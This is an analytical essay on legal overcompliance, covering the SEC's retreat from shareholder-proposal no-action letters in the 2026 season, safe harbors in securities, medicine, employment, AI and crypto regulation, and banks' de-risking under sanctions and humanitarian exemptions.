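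Companies still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder when excluding a proposal. A company that wanted a reply could declare, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. The staff would then rely only on that declaration and reply that they would not object to the exclusion. According to Mondaq's *SEC Steps Back From The Shareholder Proposal Game*, a company could have a reasonable basis even if the staff had never considered its argument, or had earlier disagreed with a company that made it.

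The old letter contained an assessment of the company's argument and a statement about enforcement. The new one contained only the statement about enforcement. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares it to a rubber stamp. Even so, nearly every company that excluded a proposal asked for one. Gerber and Gim found the declaration required to request it in about 95 percent of the notices.

That gives a rough natural experiment. The grounds for exclusion remained in force from one season to the next, but the staff stopped telling companies whether those grounds applied. If companies had relied on the staff to resolve their doubts, some should now have overcomplied by including proposals they could lawfully have left out.

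### Fewer notices, but almost as many exclusions

The proxy adviser Glass Lewis found in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) that exclusion notices fell by 48.5 percent from 2025. It concluded that companies were reluctant to exclude proposals without the SEC's backing. Mondaq's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-action Relief Process* puts the fall at 53.7 percent.

However, a company that gives notice that it intends to exclude a proposal may not end up excluding it. The shareholder may withdraw the proposal, the company may change its mind, or, under the old procedure, the staff could disagree. Morrison reports both notices and completed exclusions in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, a post for the Society for Corporate Governance. The last row and the percentage changes below are calculated from those figures.

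| | 2025 season | 2026 season | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 | −16% |
| Exclusion notices | 355 | 227 | −36% |
| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 | −9% |
| Exclusions as a share of proposals | 22% | 24% | +2 points |
| Exclusions per 100 notices | 54 | 77 | +23 |

Notices fell by 128 but exclusions fell by only 18, so most of the missing notices were of a kind that did not lead to exclusion in 2025. The change in the staff's role may explain this. In 2025, a company with a doubtful argument could send it to the staff and include the proposal if they disagreed. In 2026, the staff no longer judged the argument, so a company had little reason to send a notice unless it had more or less decided to exclude the proposal.

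The drop in submissions is enough to explain the fall in exclusions, which *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes to the SEC staff's withdrawal. If companies had excluded proposals at the 2025 rate, they would have excluded about 161 in 2026. They actually excluded 174.

The sources also count notices differently. Morrison's season runs from July through June. Glass Lewis covers meetings held through 30 June and omits notices that companies later withdrew. For 2026 only, it also omits notices filed before 17 November 2025, which probably makes the fall in its count look steeper.

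One shareholder distorts the comparison further. Chris Mueller drew 44 exclusion notices in 2025 after persistently failing to show that he was eligible to submit proposals, and he submitted none in 2026. Without those 44, the number of notices Morrison counted would have fallen by about 27 percent. If her totals included all 44 of his proposals and companies excluded them all, the exclusion rate for everyone else rose from about 18 to 24 percent. This adjustment is rough because it combines two sets of data, but it makes it harder to argue that companies became timid overall.

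The share of proposals that went to a vote rose in 2026, even though the share that companies excluded rose too. Mondaq reports that 63.9 percent of proposals to companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, went to a vote, up from 58.4 percent. A&O Shearman reports a rise from 60 to 63.5 percent. Since both shares rose, the share of proposals that were neither voted on nor excluded, such as those that shareholders withdrew after a negotiation, must have fallen. The rise in votes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies included more proposals because they were nervous. If Mondaq's and Morrison's percentages are comparable, the share neither voted on nor excluded fell from about 20 percent to about 12 percent.

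Glass Lewis's own explanation for the number of votes is weaker. It argues that submissions fell by as much as 47 percent, but that companies' reluctance to exclude proposals largely offset the fall. The 47 percent figure comes from a preview of the season published in April. Later counts by Morrison, Mondaq and A&O Shearman found a fall of between 13 and 19 percent. The number of proposals that went to a vote fell by about 12 percent, so companies' reluctance offset much less than Glass Lewis argues.

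### Did companies give up lawful exclusions?

The totals don't show that companies as a whole gave up exclusions, but some companies could have overcomplied while others took more risks. Suppose companies excluded 30 proposals in 2026 that the staff would previously have told them to include. The staff would then have accepted only 144 of the 174 exclusions, compared with the 161 expected from the 2025 rate. Companies would have given up 17 exclusions that the staff would have considered lawful, even though the overall exclusion rate went up.

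Some companies do seem to have excluded proposals without good grounds. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors, listed about 20 whose arguments its members considered weak or meritless. Its members submit proposals themselves, so the list is not impartial. In one case, though, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction requiring BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation risk from the New York State Common Retirement Fund. The company had excluded it as a matter of ordinary business.

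Lawyers who advised companies disagree about whether companies were too cautious. The most direct evidence of overcompliance is a law firm's observation, published on Mondaq, that many companies won't exclude a shareholder proposal on a ground that lacks staff precedent unless the staff agree. Gerber and Gim likewise write that companies often included proposals despite having reasonable arguments for leaving them out. But A&O Shearman found no sign that fear of lawsuits led companies to include unusually many proposals. None of the three counts cases of overcompliance, and a reasonable argument for exclusion may still be wrong.

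Gerber and Gim also list motives for including proposals that are unrelated to doubt about the law. Companies expected many proposals, especially on environmental and social topics, to attract few votes, so including them did little harm. Companies also worried that investors would vote against directors. And a shareholder could bring proposals under the company's own bylaws, which don't have Rule 14a-8's limit of one proposal per shareholder. The investment firm Trillium threatened to do this after BJ's moved to exclude its proposal on greenhouse gas emissions, and BJ's then agreed to include the original proposal. A company that includes a proposal for these reasons isn't overcomplying, because it isn't trying to avoid a breach.

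Glass Lewis reports that the share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who submits many proposals, nearly doubled. Since the total number of notices also fell by almost half, companies sent roughly as many notices about Chevedden's proposals as before, and the number aimed at the institutions fell by about three quarters or more. Yet the mix of shareholders whose proposals went to a vote stayed largely the same.

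The obvious explanation is that institutions can afford to sue, which could matter even to companies that were sure of the law. As a made-up example, suppose a company is certain to win in court but would still spend $400,000 defending a lawsuit, and excluding a proposal is worth $50,000 to it. If a pension fund has a 25 percent chance of suing, the expected cost of defense is $100,000, so the company includes the fund's proposal. If an individual has a 2 percent chance of suing over the same proposal, the expected cost is only $8,000, so the company excludes it.

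Doubt about the law adds to this effect, because a company that might lose has more to fear from a lawsuit. But the figures can't separate that fear from the cost of defending a lawsuit the company would win, or from reluctance to offend a large investor. The old letters reduced all three, so the change after the SEC stopped issuing most of them can't be attributed to overcompliance alone.

The share of notices that cited only procedural grounds fell, though it hardly changed once Glass Lewis removed Mueller's proposals from the 2025 figures. If doubt about the law had been the main influence on companies, that share should have risen, because procedural grounds are usually clear-cut. Companies remained willing to make debatable arguments, mostly against people who were unlikely to take them to court.

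### What else was different in 2026

Other changes also make the two seasons harder to compare. In 2025 the staff had issued guidance that allowed companies to exclude more environmental and social proposals. Companies could use it throughout the 2026 season, which would tend to raise the exclusion rate and hide any new caution among companies. The guidance may also have led shareholders to choose subjects that companies would find harder to exclude. A&O Shearman reports that social proposals fell by about 33 percent and environmental ones by about 32 percent, while governance proposals rose by about 21 percent.

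The staff also withdrew only partly. Companies could still get a no-objection letter and consult decades of earlier letters. The earlier letters are useful for familiar questions but become less so as shareholders think of new kinds of proposals. Results from a single season may therefore understate what companies lose when the staff stops issuing letters.

SEC chair Paul Atkins had questioned whether nonbinding proposals are a proper subject for shareholders under Delaware law, and had invited companies to seek no-action letters on that basis. The argument was new and controversial, and no company tested it, even though it was the one ground on which the staff still offered a real answer. Atkins said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that this surprised him.

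Fear of investors proved mostly unfounded. By early July, about 100 chairs of nominating and governance committees had stood for reelection at companies that had excluded proposals. Nearly half received the lowest support of any director at their company, but Gerber and Gim found that the vast majority still won more than 90 percent of the vote. They attribute most of the weaker results to other complaints about how the companies were run. The proxy adviser ISS recommended voting against one chair because the company had not explained its exclusion clearly, then reversed its recommendation when the company did.

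Lawsuits became more common but remained few. Six shareholders sued, while Morrison counted 174 exclusions. AT&T and PepsiCo settled by including the proposals, and Axon agreed to disclose its political spending. BJ's lost at the preliminary stage. UnitedHealth won when a judge agreed that a request for a report on the health effects of its acquisitions was too broad. The insurer Chubb avoided an emergency order to include a proposal about climate-related claims.

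The last three cases all depended on the ordinary business ground, and Jones Day's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform* describes the decisions as hard to reconcile. The courts have not yet provided the clear answers that the staff's letters did.

Atkins concluded that the staff's involvement was unnecessary. In the speech, which EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* summarizes, he said that the change hadn't caused the chaos many feared, and compared it to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. He is right that companies didn't exclude proposals wholesale. But the season was orderly partly because companies avoided excluding institutional investors' proposals, and shareholders who couldn't afford a lawsuit lost the only impartial review they were likely to get. The evidence fits modest overcompliance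 toward institutions, alongside some exclusions of individuals' proposals that the staff might not have allowed, but it isn't enough to estimate the amount of either.

### The 2027 season

On 14 August 2026, ahead of the next season, the Division announced that it would no longer respond to any requests about shareholder proposals, effective immediately and until further notice. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ends both the state-law exception and the no-objection letters. Companies must still file notices of the proposals they intend to exclude.

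This will be a cleaner test of what the staff's promise was worth, since companies will now have neither an assessment nor a no-objection letter. If they exclude about as many proposals as in 2026, the no-objection letter probably added little. The comparison will still be imperfect, because companies have learned how few shareholders sue and how little investors punish directors. Gerber and Gim expect companies to keep excluding mainly individuals' proposals.

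Some investors want at least part of the old procedure back. *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that the staff could limit their letters to contested exclusions or significant policy matters. The Interfaith Center and the shareholder group As You Sow sued the SEC in March 2026, arguing that the November announcement changed the rule without the public consultation the law requires.

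The SEC has since proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. In its September 2026 fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, it argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and draws it into judgments about state law that others should make. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers it likely that the SEC will adopt the proposal and face legal challenges. A&O Shearman doubts that a final decision will come in time to affect the 2027 proxy season.

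Lawyers in Delaware have drafted a replacement that would need far fewer individual answers. Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Proposals, The Delaware Way* (2026) explains that shareholders could bring up to three nonbinding proposals a year to a vote at companies worth $100 billion or more, up to two at those worth at least $50 billion, one at those worth at least $30 billion, and none at smaller companies. A shareholder would need at least $250,000 of voting stock, or $1 million together with up to nine others. If too many proposals qualified, those backed by the largest holdings would take priority. Nobody would have to decide whether a proposal concerns ordinary business, but most individual shareholders could no longer submit a proposal on their own.

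## Do safe harbors restore lawful activity, or only move it?

Nobody has to apply for a safe harbor, so most of the strategic reasons Givati gives for not asking the IRS for a ruling don't arise. But a safe harbor could lead people either to do more of what the law allows or just to rearrange their affairs to fit its conditions.

Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, contrasts the safe harbor with its opposite, the sure shipwreck, a general rule that lists conduct certain to be unlawful and leaves the rest open. Suppose the law requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed. A rule that anything up to 50 miles an hour is reasonable would be a safe harbor, and a rule that anything above 80 is unreasonable would be a sure shipwreck. With both rules in place, a court would still have to decide whether driving at 65 was reasonable.

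### Where each rule pulls people

The firm in the earlier worked example chose an activity level of about 4.4 when the legal limit could lie anywhere from 4 to 6. The table adds four firms that differ from it only in how much they gain from the activity. Each firm's benefit from activity level x is kx − x²/2, so firms with a higher k gain more. The original firm has a k of 10. As before, a firm found liable pays for all the harm it causes.

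| Keenness (k) | No added rule | Safe harbor up to 4.5 | Sure shipwreck above 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 14 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Total activity | 21.1 | 21.0 | 20.9 |

With the safe harbor, four of the five firms bunch at exactly 4.5. A firm at 4.5 has no risk of liability, while one just above it has a 25 percent chance of paying for all the harm it causes. The two more cautious firms move up to 4.5, and the two keenest move down to it. All four are better off, but total activity hardly changes.

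The sure shipwreck affects only the keenest firm, which cuts back to 4.8 because going any higher would make liability certain. It doesn't help the cautious firms, because the risk that deters them lies below 4.8. A sure shipwreck can stop people from going too far, but it is a poor remedy for overcompliance.

The effect on total activity depends largely on where the lawmaker sets the edge of the safe harbor. Total activity would rise to 23 with the edge at 5 but fall to about 20.6 with the edge at 4.2, because three firms would settle at 4.2 and two of them would have done more without the safe harbor. A lawmaker who sets the edge cautiously can therefore cause some of the overcompliance that the safe harbor was supposed to prevent.

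These results assume that the safe harbor doesn't change how firms expect a court to treat conduct above 4.5. If firms inferred from it that no court would set the limit below 4.5, the two keenest would go slightly past it, to about 4.6 and 4.9. Bunching is strongest when people learn nothing from a safe harbor about how courts would treat conduct outside it.

The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* gives a simpler example from Morse. If the government tells lobbyists that it won't question them for spending up to $10 on food and drink for an official, they will tend to spend exactly $10, including some who would otherwise have spent less.

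### Company forecasts after 1995

The best evidence that a safe harbor can increase lawful activity comes from company forecasts. In the early 1990s, US companies that published forecasts of their sales or earnings risked a shareholder lawsuit if the forecasts turned out wrong. An honest forecast was legal, but many managers preferred to say nothing.

Congress responded with a safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. *Adding Meaning to “Meaningful Cautionary Statements”* (2012) describes its conditions. A qualifying public company isn't liable for a false or misleading statement about the future if the statement was immaterial, if it came with meaningful cautionary language, or if the company didn't actually know it was false. Critics expected executives to use this protection to raise share prices with rosy predictions.

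Fear of lawsuits discourages forecasts, so the safe harbor could have led companies to publish more. But that fear can also push managers to warn investors early about bad news, so that nobody can accuse them of hiding it, and reducing the fear might have led to fewer warnings.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the Act passed, significantly more of them issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The size of the forecast errors did not change significantly, and the forecasts were no more likely to be too optimistic.

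The Act applied to every company at once, and much else changed in those years, so a rise in forecasting could have had other causes. Johnson and colleagues therefore estimated each company's risk of being sued. They found that companies at greater risk increased their forecasts more, as would be expected if the safe harbor was responsible. This strongly supports the idea that fear had been suppressing lawful statements, although the technology boom could also have affected the companies most exposed to lawsuits differently from the rest.

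An earlier version of the study covered 547 companies and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, or roughly one forecast per company per year, so many companies probably still issued none. Stanford Business School (1998) reports that the increase in forecasts came mainly from good news about the more distant future and bad news about the near future. Managers also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges for expected earnings. In 1997, however, the SEC had reported that the Act had little effect on disclosure.

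Bunching is hard to see in this case because the safe harbor requires meaningful warnings but sets no numerical threshold at which companies could stop. The lack of a number also leaves companies unsure whether they are protected, since a court may decide that their warnings weren't meaningful enough.

### Doctors who follow guidelines

Defensive medicine means ordering tests and treatments mainly to guard against lawsuits. It is a form of overcompliance in which the doctor gives up the lawful choice to do less. There seems to be a moderate amount of it in American hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied patients in the US military health system, where active-duty members can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals. Their dependents can, as can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. When base hospitals closed, active-duty patients had to go to civilian hospitals, where they could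 sue. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

Full immunity also protects careless doctors. A narrower remedy is a safe harbor for doctors who follow a recognized clinical guideline. Maine tried this in a 1990s project for doctors in obstetrics and gynecology, anesthesiology, radiology and emergency medicine. A doctor who joined could use compliance with a guideline as a defense to a malpractice claim. A patient couldn't use a departure from the guideline against the doctor unless the doctor had raised the guideline first, so the project had no "sure shipwreck", meaning a rule that defines certain conduct as a violation.

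One of the project's emergency guidelines set out when doctors needed to X-ray a patient for a broken neck, and a doctor who followed it and skipped the X-rays had a defense if sued. It was meant for cases such as a car crash victim who arrives at the hospital strapped to a board but is conscious, has no neck pain and shows no sign of nerve damage. A broken neck is extremely unlikely in such a patient, but many doctors would still have ordered X-rays for fear of what a jury would think if they were wrong.

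*Evaluation of Options for Medical Malpractice System Reform* (Mello and Kachalia 2010) reports high participation in the Maine project, ranging from 58 percent of anesthesiologists to 90 percent of obstetricians and gynecologists. But there was very little sign of an effect. An evaluation for a federal health research agency compared obstetric care in Maine before and during the project, and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Cesarean sections became less common among participating doctors, but they fell by at least as much in the comparison groups. Only 25 percent of the Maine doctors thought the project had reduced defensive medicine, and only 20 percent said it had changed how they practiced.

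The doctors did follow the guidelines for managing fetal distress more closely, and this improvement was significantly larger than in the comparison groups. So the safe harbor may have led some doctors to meet its conditions without making them less defensive overall. Many said they had already been following the guidelines, in which case the project could reassure them but not change their conduct much.

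The evaluation covered only obstetrics. The X-ray guideline might have been a better test because it specified when doctors could safely do less. GAO, the congressional audit office, tried to assess defensive medicine in Maine more broadly but lacked the data. Its *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) found that the state's main insurer would have had to combine records from six incompatible systems.

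Hardly anyone used the defense. Five years into the project, doctors had invoked a guideline in only one reported claim, and the project expired by 2000 without a doctor having used the defense in court. The guidelines covered only an estimated 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state, so few claims could have involved them. Lawyers and insurers also decided whether to use the defense, even though it was doctors who had joined the project. Defense lawyers worried that a jury would think less of a doctor who seemed to practice from a checklist, and they didn't want to rely on an untested law.

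Experiments in other states produced even less evidence. In Florida, only 20 percent of obstetricians joined a similar project on cesarean sections, and after nearly four years no doctor was known to have used the defense. Minnesota and Vermont passed laws in 1992, but Mello and Kachalia found no evaluation of either. They conclude that these experiments were too small and too poorly evaluated to provide evidence for or against safe harbors.

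Kachalia, Little and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reviewed 266 malpractice claims that closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009 to see whether a hypothetical safe harbor would have changed the outcome. It would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of the claims.

According to the blog KevinMD (2014), guidelines would have helped the doctor in three claims. Another 14 would probably have gone against the doctor, because the doctor had not followed a guideline and the patient was harmed. That could happen only if patients were allowed to use the guidelines as evidence of negligence, which Maine mostly prevented. On these numbers, guidelines that both sides could use would have hurt more doctors than they helped. They might still have been good for patients, since the researchers identified 41 cases in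 which following a guideline would have prevented the injury.

Neither result rules out an effect on defensive medicine. Claims come from injured patients who took action, while most unnecessary tests are given to patients who never sue. A safe harbor that would rarely matter in a lawsuit might still lead doctors to order fewer tests if they believed it protected them. But the Maine survey suggests that most didn't, since only 38 percent thought the project had reduced their malpractice risk. The 2019 review *Defensive Medicine* also cites survey evidence that doctors don't trust guidelines to protect them legally.

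Scope partly explains the contrast with company forecasts. The 1995 Act covered nearly everything a company might say about its future, and the company could meet the cautionary condition by adding a few paragraphs when it published. A doctor in Maine was protected for only a small part of the job, and someone else would decide years later whether the guideline fit the patient. People who can't tell whether a safe harbor covers them are likely to act much as they did without one.

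The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of US law, has since chosen a weaker rule. Its new summary of malpractice law lets a jury treat compliance with an authoritative guideline as enough to find that a doctor wasn't negligent, but doesn't require it to. Hall (2025), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, stresses that this isn't a safe harbor. He imagines a doctor who follows a federal task force's recommendation and tells a low-risk patient that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. If she sues with an expert who prefers yearly tests, the doctor can get the case to a jury by relying on the guideline, without hiring an expert.

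A patient who relies on a guideline recommending yearly tests, without an expert, would lose. Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, lawyers who represent patients, call this one-sided and object that it lets the medical profession write its own standard. Hall replies that doctors often have more than one acceptable way to treat a patient, and that guidelines often describe ideal care rather than the minimum. This is also the basic case for a safe harbor over a bright line, since meeting the conditions can be good evidence that someone acted properly even when failing to meet them proves very little.

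### Harm to people outside

In practice, people often forget that distinction. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that a safe harbor can harm people who don't meet its conditions, because others may treat their conduct as illegal even though no rule forbids it. The law then becomes stricter in effect, though no lawmaker decided that it should. She thinks this is especially likely when an intermediary applies the safe harbor to other people.

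Her leading example is E-Verify, a US government service that employers use to check whether a new employee may legally work. An employer who uses it won't face a penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. Workers can also prove their status in other ways, such as with a green card. But some employers may want the guarantee and refuse anyone who isn't in the database, including lawful workers who have changed their names or whose names are misspelled in it. Training staff to check other documents costs money, and the employer gains little from it.

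In 2004 Texas's education agency told school districts that their special education policies wouldn't raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5 percent of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7 percent to 8.6 percent. The decline may have had other causes, and a statewide average can't show how many districts stopped at the threshold. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for the average to fall by about a quarter and end up that close to 8.5. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal reprimand.

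The districts were trying to avoid an audit, but the harm fell on children who might have needed help. A district that turned away a child entitled to special education would have broken the law in its effort to avoid that audit.

In Morse's third example, the US Department of Education told colleges in the 1990s that it would consider their sports programs nondiscriminatory if the proportions of male and female athletes were close to those in the student body. A college could meet this condition by adding women's teams or by cutting men's teams. Some cut men's wrestling and gymnastics, which brought in no revenue and had few powerful supporters, while none cut football. The safe harbor encouraged colleges to offer women more opportunities, but some colleges complied by taking opportunities from athletes with less influence.

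People harmed in these ways can sometimes sue the intermediary, and occasionally the government. Morse thinks courts should sometimes strike down a safe harbor, for instance when it leads to an illegal result that the lawmaker intended or controlled. But lawsuits are uncertain, and she also recommends asking the intermediary to be more flexible. This may not help much, because the intermediary usually has a reason to be inflexible. Banks and platforms have similar incentives.

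One reply is that a clear rule is worth some inaccuracy. Judging every case correctly takes documents, experts and time, and people who lack them may give up the activity altogether. Morse herself calls safe harbors invaluable administrative tools. A lobbyist who buys a slightly cheaper lunch because of a $10 threshold has lost almost nothing and no longer needs a lawyer's advice on whether the lunch is allowed.

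The reply works well for the lobbyist because the person who relies on the safe harbor also bears most of the harm from its inaccuracy. It is much weaker for E-Verify, where the employer gets the certainty and the worker with the misspelled name loses the job. In such cases lawmakers could keep the clear rule but protect employers who use the database only if they give anyone who fails the check a fair chance to show other documents. That condition would make the safe harbor more burdensome to use and therefore less attractive to some employers.

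### Supervised testing and self-certification

Several newer schemes for AI and cryptocurrency offer protection like that of a safe harbor but differ in who checks the conditions. Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a national authority's supervision, following a plan they have agreed on. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

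This protection resembles a safe harbor, but a company has to apply for it and work under an official's supervision, so the sandbox shares some of the drawbacks of an advance ruling. However, the authority can correct a mistake during the test, which it can't do for a company that quietly relies on a general rule.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside researchers may avoid useful safety tests because an AI company could sue them or suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of service. It proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules, which they could do without a new law. But a researcher would still need to know who decides what counts as good faith, especially if the findings embarrass the company that made the promise.

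In August 2026 the SEC proposed a safe harbor for crypto tokens that would apply without any advance check. Companies often sell these tokens to raise money for a project. If buyers expect to profit from the company's essential work on the project, the sale may involve an investment contract, which is a kind of security under US law. The token's later status is often unclear, because the company may finish the work or abandon it.

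Under the proposal, the company could end the doubt by filing a form certifying that it had completed or permanently stopped the essential managerial work it promised, and that it didn't intend to promise more (Croke Fairchild, *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”*, 2026). The safe harbor would take effect on filing, without SEC staff review, but it would bind the SEC only if the conditions were actually met. Private plaintiffs and state regulators could still argue that the token was a security.

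Filing is quick and cheap, but it leaves much of the original doubt. Suppose a company promised to build a payment network, launched it, and still fixes bugs. The SEC says that maintenance and security work on a functioning network doesn't count as essential, so the company could probably file. If it also promised that the network would be "fully decentralized," it would have to show that it had met its own definition of that term. An honest company with a vague definition might be as nervous after filing as before. A company that plans ahead would probably promise less in the first place, which is another way of adjusting its conduct to just qualify for a safe harbor.

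Unlike using an ordinary safe harbor, filing may also imply that the company's token was subject to an investment contract until then, which could be a problem if the company had never registered it. The SEC asks in the proposal whether this would make companies reluctant to file. Companies that already worry about their past conduct are the most likely to hold back, even though they most need the reassurance.

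## Why do banks and platforms still refuse what a license or safe harbor permits?

An aid group can be legally allowed to pay for medicine in Yemen and still be unable to, because it needs a bank to send the money. The bank is an intermediary whose caution limits what others can do, so telling the aid group that the payment is lawful doesn't help if the bank won't send it.

Suppose the bank earns a $100 fee on the transfer and spends $60 checking it. If the money reaches a sanctioned person, the bank may face a $5 million penalty. The remaining $40 makes the transfer worthwhile only if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 125,000. A bank that puts the chance at 1 in 50,000 expects to lose $100 in penalties, so it refuses. The bank doesn't consider the value of the medicine, and refusing a lawful transfer costs it nothing.

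The figures are invented, but they help in comparing remedies. Call the fee f, the cost of checking k, the chance of a penalty r and the size of the penalty S. If the bank also had to pay an amount w for refusing a lawful transfer, it would send the money when

f + w > k + rS

At present w is close to zero. A license that cut r from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000 would halve the expected penalty to $50, which is still more than $40, so the bank would still refuse. Permission can therefore remove much of the legal risk without changing what the bank does. If checking cost more than $100, the bank would refuse even a risk-free transfer. The reason would then be cost, as with the forum owner's legal bills, rather than overcompliance.

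### Why banks keep well inside the line

US sanctions mostly forbid dealings with people and organizations on lists kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Verdier (2023), in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, explains why banks often refuse dealings that the sanctions allow. In March 2022, for example, the US listed the chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, while Sberbank itself was under narrower restrictions. A chief executive has authority over almost everything a bank does, so it was unclear which dealings with Sberbank were still safe.

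Staying close to the legal limit can also look like evasion. Several foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned countries or parties from payment messages before sending them to US banks. They argued that their staff had already checked the payments and that they only wanted to avoid needless delays. Many paid large fines anyway. Under export control rules, the US Commerce Department fined FedEx for delivering packages that contained controlled goods, although FedEx said it couldn't know what was in the millions of packages it carries. An appeals court accepted the department's view that FedEx could be liable without being at fault. Under a rule like that, careful checking lowers the risk of a penalty but can't remove it.

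Verdier concludes that overcompliance is a rational response to vague rules, and that governments may have good reason to keep the rules vague, since precise answers can help people evade them. But he thinks harm to innocent third parties justifies clearer rules for some transactions. Smith and Poplin (2023) are more critical. In *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”*, they argue that companies' excessive caution has at times undermined US foreign policy.

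### Licenses and comfort letters

A general license is a published authorization that lets anyone, without applying, carry out a type of transaction that sanctions would otherwise forbid. A comfort letter is a written assurance from officials that a bank or other named recipient won't get into trouble over specified dealings.

Russian grain exports show why a bank might want more than a general license. In July 2022 the US Treasury (2022) stated that it had not sanctioned agricultural trade with Russia and issued a broad general license for related transactions. But *US allowed JPMorgan to process payment for Russian agricultural exports* reports that companies remained wary of Russian business even where the law permitted it. In 2023 the State Department and the Treasury asked JPMorgan to make one "very limited and highly monitored" payment for agricultural exports, according to an unnamed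 source in Hellenic Shipping News' *US allowed JPMorgan payment route for Russian grain export*.

JPMorgan handled some grain payments over the next few months, with reassurances from the US government. The Russian foreign ministry said the bank closed the channel on 2 August, according to The Dairy Site's *JPMorgan has stopped processing grain payments, Russia says* (2023). Russia had pulled out of the related deal on Ukrainian grain in July, so the US government may have stopped asking the bank to process the payments. Either way, a public license had not been enough to create the channel, which stayed open only briefly even with private reassurance.

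A later letter was broader. After the US blocked the Russian bank Gazprombank, Mongolia needed a way to pay for energy. The *OFAC comfort letter in re Mongolia related Gazprombank transactions* states that non-US banks would not risk sanctions under the relevant order for processing payments for oil, gas and electricity consumed in Mongolia. It therefore covers the non-US bank that first sends such a payment and any other non-US banks that handle it.

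### The humanitarian exemption

On 9 December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. Earlier exemptions were ad hoc and worked in different ways, according to *Treasury Department Implements Security Council Resolution Establishing a Humanitarian Carveout*. The new exemption expressly covers processing payments, so it protects banks as well as aid groups. It applies only to certain kinds of organization, including UN bodies and nonprofits that take part in UN aid plans, and the Council asked them to make reasonable efforts to keep sanctioned people from benefiting.

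The *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023), from Harvard Law School's PILAC program, explains that the resolution requires governments to permit these payments and not to treat them as violations. But the resolution does not require banks to send the money.

The US issued general licenses matching the UN exemption within weeks. By late 2024 the European Union had put humanitarian exemptions into 34 of its 41 sanctions programs, according to Debarre's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (2024). The UN exemption originally covered the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida for only two years, but the Security Council extended that coverage indefinitely in December 2024, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*.

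### Did payments become easier?

Debarre reports that money-transfer companies in Libya and northwest Syria began to accept aid groups they had turned away. In Yemen, one group got a blocked payment released by showing the exemption to the bank's compliance chief. That case suggests that some refusals come from ignorance of the rules and that explaining the rules can resolve them, at least for groups that can get a meeting with the right person.

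The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organization, saw bank investigations of its payments fall by 40 percent in the months after the resolution. By November 2023, however, it was reporting a 300 percent rise in "de-risking", in which banks drop or restrict customers they consider risky. If both figures measure the same thing and the rise started from the lower level, 100 investigations before the resolution would have become 60 and then 240.

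The exemption did not change, so something else must have changed the banks' behavior. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, links the rise to outbreaks of conflict and describes how false information after the October 7 attacks on Israel made banks uncertain about payments to Gaza. Debarre also suspects the practices of some correspondent banks, which handle payments for other banks. War may also have increased the real risk of money reaching armed groups, so some of the added caution may have been justified.

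Delays remained common in 2023, when 32 percent of payments to Syria arrived three to ten months late, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations on strengthening national tri-sector groups*.

The best recent survey covered only 20 US nonprofits. The advocacy group Charity & Security Network conducted it in November and December 2025 for its *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force*. Three nonprofits said their access to banking had improved because of the 2022 general licenses and later Treasury guidance. Seven had seen no change since 2016, and ten weren't sure. Fifteen reported delayed or rejected transfers since 2016.

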